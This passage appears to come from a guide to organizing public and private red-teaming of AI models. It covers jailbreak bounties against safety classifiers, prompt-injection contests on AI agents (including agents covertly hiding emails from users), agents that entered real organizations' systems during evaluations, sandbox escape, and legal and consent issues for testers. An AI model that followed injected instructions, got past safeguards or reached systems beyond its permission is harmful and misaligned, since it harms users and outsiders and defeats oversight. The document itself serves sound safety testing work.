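The public test also exposed a weakness that automated tests had missed. Sharma and colleagues had tested the later classifiers against thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks. The guarded model refused more than 95%, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. No single method got the model to answer all ten of their questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Human testers found a universal jailbreak in less than a week. Automated tests can only use attacks that somebody has thought to include, so good results from them are a poor reason to skip human testing.

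### How much a partial jailbreak matters

Both tests treated a universal jailbreak as the main prize. Private testers didn't find one, but they did get some harmful information out of the prototype, so the result can sound more reassuring than it is. More than 30 reports met the half-detail standard on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. A different choice of questions could therefore have made the same safeguard look much stronger or weaker.

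Sharma and colleagues defend the focus on universal jailbreaks by pointing out that making a weapon takes many steps. A beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them and can't tell when the model is wrong. The best private tester's 60% success rate under the stricter standard can roughly illustrate the problem. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a good answer for each step and needed good answers for all ten steps of a process, the chance of success would be 0.6%.

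This argument works best for complete beginners. Someone with a chemistry degree might need help with only two steps, and would have a 36% chance of getting it. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a method that gets past the classifiers on one question may well work on similar ones. A report on a test like this should therefore list which questions testers got answered, how many testers succeeded on each, and whether anyone got answers to all of them.

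Some of the apparent successes were also less dangerous than their scores suggested. Many high-scoring answers contained the terms the grader checked for but would have been little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers had mostly beaten the grading system instead of the classifiers. The researchers had a reason to prefer this explanation because they were judging their own company's safeguard, but they published two of the disputed answers next to one from an unguarded model so that readers could compare them.

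### Later private bounties

After the public test, Anthropic returned to private testing. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It invited testers from the 2024 bounty and let others apply. The company said it kept the program invitation-only so it could respond to submissions quickly.

Private testers did better in these later programs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares bounty results for four versions of the safeguard. Testers again had to get the model to answer weapons questions, this time eight of them. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it got all eight answered.

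| Version of the safeguard | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| The version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

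Private testers found four universal jailbreaks for the first version in the table, which had the same basic design as the one in the public test. This is good evidence that privacy wasn't what stopped testers in 2024. The prototype's extreme caution is a more likely explanation.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the last version was the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to rank them all with confidence. If the last two versions were equally robust and the six vulnerabilities found in them were spread randomly across the queries, the last version would have one or none about half the time. Even compared with the first version, chance alone would produce a gap this favorable to the last version about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between programs, so testers weren't doing quite the same task.

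The zeros in the last column need even more care. Bounty testers sent 569,000 queries to the third version without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, though doing so took a lot of effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it might have believed that the third version had no universal jailbreaks.

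### Large public exercises

Public exercises with many participants have often tried to cover a wide range of problems, while Anthropic's tests concentrated on one. An early example is the 2023 DEF CON event that Rumman Chowdhury helped coordinate, where 2,244 people tested eight models in more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics.

These totals are less impressive when divided up. Each person had about eight conversations on average. Eight models and 21 topics make 168 combinations, so an even spread would have given each about 100 conversations. The spread was probably uneven, since Feffer and colleagues found that crowds like this tend to favor easy attacks.

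The organizers reported that the most successful approaches were often hard to tell apart from ordinary prompt writing. They also found that people could trigger biased answers by accident, for example by mentioning something about themselves to give the model context. Developers have long since replaced the models involved, so these findings are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that an event full of ordinary users can find problems that a specialist hunting for a universal jailbreak might never notice.

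Chowdhury and her colleagues at Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes tests of AI, ran three more exercises in late 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises as a model for governments that want to involve the public.

The first was a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held online in September and October. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models, trying to get harmful food advice from one that planned meals, factual errors or nonsensical plans from one that gave travel advice, and spoilers from one that answered questions about films and television.

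A leaked spoiler does little harm, so this test was a safe way to learn how people get a model to reveal information it should withhold. But an organizer can't assume that the same people would succeed against a better-defended secret.

The second exercise took place in October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Humane Intelligence drew its testers from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST pilot and divided them into two teams. Four model owners had submitted systems for office work, including one that generated video and one that answered questions about documents. Testers looked for failures in six categories from a NIST guide to AI risks. They also judged whether the guide was useful for this kind of testing.

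Kennedy and colleagues call the CAMLIS event public, but only about the top 7% of those who had enrolled in the pilot could take part. In practice, the pilot was the open first round of a single program, and the CAMLIS event was the selective second round. Gray Swan similarly recruits private testers from its Arena.

In the third exercise, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tested for bias in nine countries and languages, with participants both in person and online. A safeguard that works in English may miss an insult that is obvious to speakers of another language. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced data for new tests and identified problems that Singapore's government is now working on.

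The paper, which summarizes a conference presentation, argues that all three exercises show public testing can deliver meaningful results. It explains how the exercises worked but does not report how many attacks succeeded, which models failed or what the CAMLIS testers thought of the NIST guide. Several of its authors also belong to the organizations that ran the exercises. The paper is a useful source of designs to copy, but readers can't check from it whether those designs worked.

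### Gray Swan's agent contests

Gray Swan has published much fuller results from its contests. The largest set comes from the 2025 contest that the British and American government institutes helped judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes that contest. From March 8 to April 6, almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking AI agents based on 22 models.

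Gray Swan and its partners wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. In some, testers tried to make an agent reveal private data, such as another patient's medical records. In others, they tried to give the agent a goal that conflicted with its rules, get prohibited content from it, or make it take a forbidden action. The agents had false names so that testers wouldn't know whose model they were attacking. An automated system judged the entries, and testers could appeal to human experts.

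Several of the models had not yet been released, so the contest showed that open entry can be combined with early access. Gray Swan's simulated environments limited what the models could do, and the false names made it harder for testers to learn which company was about to release which model.

Testers made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, including against every model in all 44 scenarios. Anthropic's models resisted best. Some of the contest's sponsors had developed models that did badly, which gives the results some credibility, though alarming results are also good for Gray Swan's business.

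Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions, the contest's main measure. Only 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million), because a single session can contain many attempts. Comparing one contest's session rate with another's attempt rate could make agents seem to have improved or deteriorated when nothing had changed.

Testers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they used prompt injections, but in only 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly. This is a concern for anyone who lets an agent read their email. A company can ban a customer who keeps typing abusive requests, but a prompt injection can come from someone who has never opened an account.

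Some attacks from the contest also worked on models they were not written for. Gray Swan selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. These rates are high partly because Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked, but they show that a developer can learn about its model from a contest it did not enter.

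More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work well on less resistant ones, so a tester who defeats a highly resistant model may have found a problem that affects the whole industry.

### The follow-up contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a smaller contest that Gray Swan held next, with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. The task was harder, because testers usually had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final message. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent deadline as read, then give its user a summary of only the day's other messages.

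Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was 3.2%, close to the 3.4% of the earlier contest. The models, scenarios and definition of success had all changed, so the similar rates are not evidence that agents had stayed equally vulnerable.

Even the best rate leaves a substantial risk from repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Attempts in a contest aren't independent, because testers learn from their failures and some are much better than others. A low success rate could also be enough for a spammer who sends the same message to thousands of agents.

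Contest conditions also differed from real life. Testers could see the agent's conversation before they attacked and knew which action they had to trigger. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, to be fair to models without it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. They didn't study attackers who adapt over several turns.

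The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model by the developer Reflection, reports that Gray Swan ran further rounds of the contest through August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round because developers can train their models against old ones. This keeps the contest difficult but makes it hard to tell whether agents are improving. Gray Swan could compare rounds by keeping a few scenarios secret and repeating them each time.

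### What head counts and hours measure

Organizers often advertise how many people took part in a test and for how long, but these numbers are useful only if readers know how the organizer counted. NIST counted 457 people who had enrolled, but some may never have attacked anything. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited to its 2024 bounty became active. Anthropic could have claimed almost 14,000 testers and more than 10,000 hours for its public test, and it deserves credit for leading with the smaller figures.

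Hours are harder to count than people because testers don't record when they work. Sharma and colleagues divided the bounty into short periods and assumed that a tester was working during any period in which they sent a query. They chose the length of the periods by comparing their estimates with the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours comes from the low end of that range. Testers may still have exaggerated their hours, though Anthropic told them that their pay for the survey did not depend on their answers.

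Some participants may use their free access for things other than testing. Cunningham and colleagues suspected this in the later bounties, so when they counted queries, they left out users whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less. An organizer who skips this step could mistake ordinary use for evidence that a safeguard is strong.

Totals also don't show how much each tester contributed. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. If one of these people is unavailable, a contest with hundreds of entrants may find far fewer flaws. Organizers could show how much a result depends on the best testers by publishing the share of successes that came from the top ten.

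Testers may not find most of the flaws even if they spend more hours looking. In the follow-up contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose in roughly a straight line as attempts increased. The line would have flattened if testers had been running out of ways to succeed. Many of the later successes were probably variations on earlier ones, so the line doesn't prove that testers kept finding new kinds of flaw. But the organizers had no reason to think that another week of testing would have been useless.

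The time testers need to find a serious flaw is often more informative than their total hours, because it suggests how much work an attacker would have to do. Testers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks found in the first of Anthropic's later bounties took an average of 27 hours each. The only one found for the next version took 100 hours. This suggests that the newer design was harder to jailbreak, though a single jailbreak is very weak evidence. These figures also measure only the work of the first person to find each flaw. If that person posts the jailbreak online, the next attacker may need only a few minutes.

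## Getting permission to test, from the developer and from anyone else affected

Everyone who attacked Anthropic's classifiers in the 2024 and 2025 tests had the company's permission. Without it, their questions would have broken Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models. Most developers have a similar policy, because a criminal and a researcher looking for the same jailbreak send much the same messages.

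An organizer needs the developer's permission before testing starts, and may also need permission from others the test affects. For example, if an AI agent visits a hospital's website during the test, the developer can't consent on the hospital's behalf.

### What testers risk without permission

The most likely penalty is the loss of an account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney did so most often. Without warning, explanation or refunds, it repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator plagiarized existing work. Researchers often need the same account for other studies, so a ban can end more than one project.

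Fear of a ban also affects what people study. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers may choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or first wait to see whether a company punishes someone else. They drew this from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. The real effect could be larger, because the discussions left out anyone who had given up. But the authors were also arguing for a change that would benefit them.

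A lawsuit is less likely but could cost far more. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorization or exceeds the access it has allowed. Many violations are also crimes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the act to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its model.

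In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also may not cover all AI testing. Trying to make an agent leak passwords is security research, but checking whether a chatbot gives Black and white patients different advice may not be. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, makes this point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applies to AI, but had not received an answer when it launched its own framework in January 2026.

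Testers outside the US are subject to their own countries' computer-misuse laws, which US policy doesn't change. In a February 2026 letter, HackerOne (2026) asked the British government to promote safe harbors for good-faith AI security research.

### The US rule against bypassing technical protections

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing technical measures, such as the encryption on a film disc, that control access to copyrighted works. AI researchers worry about it because copyright also covers software, and developers put their models behind logins, usage limits and safeguards. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

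Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to test generative AI for harmful outputs, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing ones. Opponents replied that the wording was too broad and that the researchers hadn't explained which protections they needed to bypass. A Commerce Department agency supported an exemption, citing academics who said that section 1201 discouraged their work.

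The Librarian refused the request in October 2024. According to the Federal Register (2024), the head of the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 would not have helped. The Office's Suzy Wilson said the decision was not a judgment on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

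The refusal was partly good news for testers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office does not think that testers violate section 1201 by using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around limits on how fast they can send requests. The Center supports legal protection for AI researchers and had reason to present the outcome as a win, but its article also warns that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security is probably still illegal. A method that doesn't violate section 1201 can still violate a contract, and a developer can ban a tester's new account too.

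The 2024 decision still stands, and the next review is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives supporters of new exemptions until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Anyone planning a test before October 2027 should assume that AI research has no exemption of its own. The existing exemption for security research covers work on lawfully acquired devices or with the system owner's authorization, so a developer's written permission may help here too.

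### What a safe harbor can promise

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make up for these gaps in the law with two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which the developer would not sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the test.

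Under a technical safe harbor, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts and would let anyone it did suspend appeal. Researchers need this as well as a promise not to sue, because losing access to their accounts can stop their work even if they face no lawsuit.

The developer still has to distinguish researchers from criminals. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to that institution and hold it responsible. They concede that a developer might pick only a few partners or leave out important ones. Their alternative is to review suspensions afterward and make the criteria and outcomes public. Under either approach, protection would depend on conduct, so a tester who sold a weapon recipe couldn't escape the consequences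 by calling it research.

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

Anthropic has been more cautious. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), it promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that a company not have this sole discretion. The policy also excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but this safe harbor doesn't cover the testing needed to find them. Testers in its jailbreak programs have to rely on the terms of those programs instead.

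*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and others, extended the proposal to cover reporting as well as permission. It called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security, safe harbors for the people who use them, and a system for sending each report to every company the flaw affects. Such a system would be useful because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. But a tester needs each company's permission to check whether it does, since no developer can waive another's terms.

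In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its terms, and supports the researcher if someone else makes a claim over authorized work. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the company can't withdraw this protection retroactively and shouldn't decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne wants them to look to accepted practice in security research, but this may not help a tester much if the company won't change its position.

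New HackerOne programs get the platform's older safe harbor for security research by default, but their owners have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in adds a badge to the program's page but doesn't change the program's scope, so testers still have to check which models they may attack.

| Risk to the tester | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's AI safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sues | The developer promises not to | The developer promises not to |
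| The developer closes the tester's account | Reasonable efforts to avoid this, an appeal, and reinstatement after a mistake | Limited exemptions from the terms of service |
| Another company sues | The developer makes it known that the research was in good faith | The developer supports the tester |
| A prosecutor brings charges | No protection | No protection |

A company can't prevent a prosecution, but its written authorization would probably help a tester defend against a claim of unauthorized access. It wouldn't help if the output itself was illegal. In some places, generating certain images is a crime even if the purpose is to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments protect responsible testing of this kind, by statute if necessary. Until they do, an organizer should exclude such content from the test's scope, even if the developer has agreed to it.

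### How OpenAI writes a scope

A safe harbor protects only testers who stay within a program's scope. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, is a useful example because it covers agents, which often need to use other companies' services.

| Part of the scope | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Products | OpenAI's own, including its browser and ChatGPT Agent |
| Accounts | Testers use accounts they own |
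| Outside services | Tests of connections to outside tools must comply with the terms of any third parties |
| Flaws it wants | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade bans or controls on automated use |
| Flaws it doesn't want | Jailbreaks, and other policy bypasses with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse |
| Evidence | Reports of other harmful agent actions must show plausible and material harm |

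Suppose a tester wants to know whether a web page can trick the browser agent into forwarding its user's emails. She can use her own account, with a mailbox of invented messages, and hide the instructions on her own website. The email provider is still an outside service, so she should check its terms too. If she posted the instructions on a public forum instead, a stranger's agent might read them and forward real emails.

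OpenAI can't waive an outside company's terms. If a calendar service bans automated access, a tester who wants to attack an agent through it has to ask the service for permission or build an imitation of it.

The program puts jailbreaks "out of scope", which could mean only that OpenAI won't pay for them, or that testers have no permission to attempt them. SecurityWeek reports that the program follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions. In the 2024 version of those rules, OpenAI authorized testing that complied with its policy and told testers to test only in-scope systems. Because a jailbreak is a method, not a system, and OpenAI's safe harbor also covers some model research, even a careful tester might be unsure whether jailbreaking is allowed. Organizers can avoid this problem by listing what they will pay for separately from what testers may do.

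OpenAI will also consider rewards for unlisted flaws that could directly harm users and that it could fix with a specific step. This encourages testers to report unexpected flaws but gives them no assurance before they start. A tester with an unusual idea should describe it to the organizer and get a written answer before trying it.

### Outsiders who never agreed

Some tests need permission from several organizations. Suppose a city council wants residents to attack a housing chatbot built on a commercial model. The council can permit attacks on its own website but can't waive the model developer's usage policy. If the developer mistakes the residents' messages for abuse, it might cut off the chatbot for everyone. The council should get written permission from the developer and from any company that hosts the website. Adopting HackerOne's safe harbor wouldn't be enough, because it covers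 only AI systems that the council owns or controls.

The council can at least list these companies before the test, but an agent may reach a system that nobody thought to list. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under evaluation had entered real organizations' systems. Those organizations had no chance to refuse. The tests were not crowdsourced, so the incidents are not evidence about whether members of the public are careless, but they show that even a test run by professionals can affect outsiders.

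A written scope offers limited protection against this danger. A person can follow a rule about staying out of other companies' systems, but an agent may break it while trying to finish its task. The organizer therefore has to enforce the limits of an agent test technically, by blocking every connection it hasn't approved.

A crowd also makes rare accidents more likely. Testers made about 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of sending an agent into a real system, a contest of that size would have an 83% chance of at least one intrusion. Gray Swan's simulated environments should make the chance per attempt much smaller, but an organizer that lets agents use the live internet can't assume its risk is that low.

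### Keeping agents under control

The main precaution is a sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything real. For example, an agent might see an imitation bank with invented customers. Gray Swan checks its own sandboxes, has third parties try to escape from them, and watches during a contest for signs that an agent has used an unknown software flaw to get out.

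Gray Swan also requires a person to operate each agent, and Kahn reports that an operator who ignores a misbehaving agent is banned from future competitions as well as the current one. These rules give operators a reason to watch their agents and make it harder to blame an intrusion on the agent alone.

But a contestant can be responsible for an agent without being able to control it. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions an hour, far more than a person can check carefully. A contestant with ten agents would not really control them. An organizer could limit how many agents each person runs and require approval before an agent takes risky steps, such as logging in to an unfamiliar service.

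Contestants should also be able to stop an agent immediately. Staff need this ability too, because a contestant close to winning a prize may be tempted to let a suspicious run continue. If an agent gets out, its owner should first cut off its access, but someone also has to warn the organization it has reached. Before the test begins, the organizer should decide who will give that warning.

### A model permission clause

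A developer running its own test could start from the following clause and have a lawyer adapt it to local law. Testers' consent to the risks of the work needs a separate document.

> We authorize you to test the systems listed in the attached scope, by the methods and on the dates given there. We waive any part of our terms of service or usage policy that would forbid this testing. If you follow these rules in good faith, we will not sue you, report you to the police or close your account. If we think you have broken the rules, we will explain why, and you may appeal to the independent reviewer named in the scope. We will not withdraw this permission for work you have already done. If someone else takes action against you over testing we authorized, we will confirm in writing that you had our permission. We cannot permit you to enter other people's systems or protect you from prosecution.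 If you reach a system or data belonging to someone else, stop at once, tell us, and delete any copies after we confirm we have your report.

Even a sincere promise can fail if the rest of the company doesn't know about it. Abuse-detection software may suspend a tester on the first day, so the organizer should give the abuse team a list of testers' accounts in advance. The usage policy may also contradict the permission clause. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI dealt with this by giving the bounty policy priority over other agreements.

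A developer can also weaken its promise through its definition of good faith. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". The Justice Department's otherwise similar definition mentions only individuals and the public. IBM can reasonably ask testers not to damage its computers, but a company could also use this wording to claim that an embarrassing report had harmed it. Testers would be safer if the definition said "damage to our systems" instead.

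Some companies grant a safe harbor only once a tester accepts their terms, often while submitting a report. HackerOne warns that this can leave testers unsure whether their earlier work is protected. It recommends that protection apply by default to all good-faith research that testers disclose ethically.

Finally, if a developer forwards a tester's report to the maker of a connected tool, that company might sue the tester. GitHub shares a researcher's name with an outside company only if the researcher agrees in writing. Before it shares even anonymous details, it tells the researcher and gets the other company to commit not to take legal action. Organizers of agent tests should copy this rule, because many of the flaws their testers find will involve other companies' software.

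### Testing without the developer's consent

Some researchers test released models without permission, and others ask but never get an answer. Longpre and colleagues point out that the terms of popular developers prohibited much of the published research on jailbreaks. If everyone had obeyed those terms, developers and the public would have known less about how safeguards fail.

The main argument for testing without the developer's consent is that developers have a reason to refuse tests that might embarrass them. Midjourney, for example, suspended the artist who investigated plagiarism and changed its terms to threaten account suspension or legal action over such research. A rule that outsiders must always get consent would let a company decide which of its failures the public hears about. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) extends this concern to national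 security, since without independent research nobody knows what risks a model on the market may pose. A consent rule also wouldn't stop criminals, who will test models without permission.

The main argument against testing without permission is that the developer can't tell what an unknown tester intends. A tester who has no agreement with the developer and finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons hasn't promised to store it safely or report it, and anyone can claim good faith after getting caught. The developer may also spend days investigating an apparent attack that turns out to be research. The tester also accepted the developer's terms when opening the account.

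These objections are stronger for some tests than others. A developer that sells a model to the public should expect scrutiny, much as a carmaker should expect magazines to test its cars. The comparison is imperfect because a magazine can buy the car, while a chatbot tester uses the developer's computers. But a researcher who uses her own account to ask whether a chatbot gives tenants bad advice puts nobody in danger, and the public has a strong interest in the answer. The case for testing is much weaker when the test could produce a weapon recipe.

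The developer's consent also matters less than a bystander's. A hospital whose records an agent opens has not released a product or invited anyone to try one. The public benefit of testing the agent doesn't justify using the hospital's real systems when a simulation would be enough.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model they can download and run on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues report that Meta's Llama models were popular with red teamers because Meta had no account to suspend. The license still limits what users may do. Under the Llama 2 license, for example, users could lose their rights if they relied on the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Findings from one model also may not apply to another, so testing downloadable models can't replace testing the products that most people use.

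A researcher who tests a model without permission should at least use invented data, keep agents off live systems, avoid generating illegal content, and tell the developer about any serious flaw before telling the public. These precautions make the test less likely to hurt someone, but they don't remove the legal risk.

An organizer has less excuse than a lone researcher for skipping permission. The researcher can choose to risk her own account, but an organizer who invites 500 people to break a developer's terms puts their accounts at risk, and many of them won't have read the terms or be able to afford a lawyer. If the developer refuses, the organizer should choose another model or leave the test to researchers who understand the risk.

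## Getting informed consent from testers

Even with the developer's permission, an organizer needs the testers' consent. Testers may see disturbing content, and the test usually leaves a record of everything they type, which companies may keep using for years.

Researchers who study people have to get informed consent, which means giving each person the information that matters to the decision, making sure the person understands it, leaving them free to refuse, and letting them withdraw later. A signature doesn't prove all of this. Someone who signs a form in a language he reads poorly may not have understood it, and an employee who signs while her manager watches may not have felt free to refuse.

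The consent form for SaikoCTF, a hacking contest that was also a psychology study, is a good model. According to *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025), it explained the purpose and methods of the research, gave a detailed schedule, and described the risks and how the researchers would reduce them. The researchers also told players how they would keep the data confidential, and anyone could decline or withdraw at any time.

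### When a test needs ethics review

Research on people often needs approval from an independent committee before it starts. In the United States this is an institutional review board (IRB), and in Britain a research ethics committee. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends that the reviewers include scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics.

The US federal rules on human subjects research, 45 CFR 46, define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a human subject as, roughly, a living person about whom the researcher gathers information. Whether testers count as human subjects therefore depends mostly on whether the organizer is studying them or only the model. Suppose 50 people attack a chatbot. An organizer that just sends the developer a list of the attacks that worked is studying the chatbot,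 but if it also publishes a comparison of how teenagers and pensioners behaved, it is studying people.

It is sometimes easy to tell whether a study is research on people. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul to draw biased answers from chatbots. The researchers measured the participants' mood and self-esteem before and after, so this was clearly research on people. So was *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of humans and AI in cyber defense, which the Rutgers University IRB approved through a quicker process for research with minimal risk. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for automated red teaming, in which software writes the attacks, states that it involves no human subjects.

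Public contests and bounties often fall between testing models and studying people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper from Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, is about models, but it also sorts the contestants' attacks by strategy and prints examples. Anthropic surveyed 69 of its bounty testers about their hours. Before the first session, while they can still change the consent form, organizers of such projects should ask a review board whether they need approval.

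The law may not require a company to get testers' informed consent. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) says US law requires researchers who study people to consult an institutional review board, but this is too broad because the federal rules mainly cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The paper also reviewed physical tests of attacks on AI, such as a T-shirt designed to fool a vision system, and found that none of the studies discussed consent procedures or formal approval. It suggests that some researchers may have tested only themselves or their friends.

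Microsoft Research set up its own review body outside the IRB system in 2013, and Google DeepMind did so in 2019. A company board is better than none but less independent than an outside one. Small organizers can use an outside board too. Pearl IRB, for example, approved the interviews with testers and organizers for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

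### What to tell testers before they start

An event that isn't research still needs consent, and published agreements can leave out most of what a tester would want to know. GSMA, the trade association for mobile networks, published the participation agreement for its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* (2025). The agreement covers the 25-minute session length, the requirement that two of three judges approve an entry, and how GSMA breaks ties. It does not mention offensive content, logging, what happens to the entries, or leaving early. GSMA may have covered these in the rules it announced on the day, but by then people had already traveled to the event.

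The organizer should describe the content testers might see in its first advertisement. Kim and colleagues warned potential applicants that they might see offensive material about their educational background. This was more useful than a general warning because a graduate could decide whether to spend two hours reading insults about universities like her own.

Testers also need to know what the organizer will log and who will receive a copy. At the 2023 DEF CON event, people tested models from eight developers on a platform built by another company, Scale AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. A participant might reasonably have wondered which of these companies would keep their messages.

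Testers can easily misunderstand what owning their work means. Under Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), users keep the rights to what they type and own the model's answers. But the contest rules on Gray Swan's Arena page in 2025 gave the company and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide license to use and share each entry for any purpose. A tester could therefore own an attack but be unable to stop Gray Swan from selling it. The organizer should explain the license when it tells testers what they own.

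"We will use your data to improve safety" is also too vague. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the companies at DEF CON planned to use all the contest data to make their systems safer. This could mean adjusting a filter or training every future model on the transcripts. Testers should know which, and whether they can take part without letting their transcripts be used for training.

Organizers should also say whether they will publish transcripts. Humane Intelligence released the DEF CON conversations as a "semi-public" dataset, according to the organizers' account reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Developers can use the dataset to measure how often a model refuses requests or gives toxic answers. When LMSYS launched *RedTeam Arena* (2024), a game in which players try to get models to say bad words, it announced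 that it planned to open the data after a short delay. Players who read the announcement knew about the plan but not how long they had to object.

Organizers should also tell testers what proof of identity they require, how long they will keep it, and whether a nickname is acceptable. Gray Swan's contest rules allowed one registration per person, required entrants to be at least 18, and barred participation from five countries, but included no explanation of how the company checked ages. Entrants in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest had to give their country accurately, and the names of winning accounts appeared on a public leaderboard.

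Finally, testers need to know what happens if they stop. SaikoCTF players could withdraw whenever they liked, but leaving a program doesn't always end the organizer's right to use what a tester submitted. Under Robust Intelligence's *Terms of Service*, which cover a website for reporting AI risks, the company's license to use a submission continues after the user closes their account.

### Cases where consent is difficult

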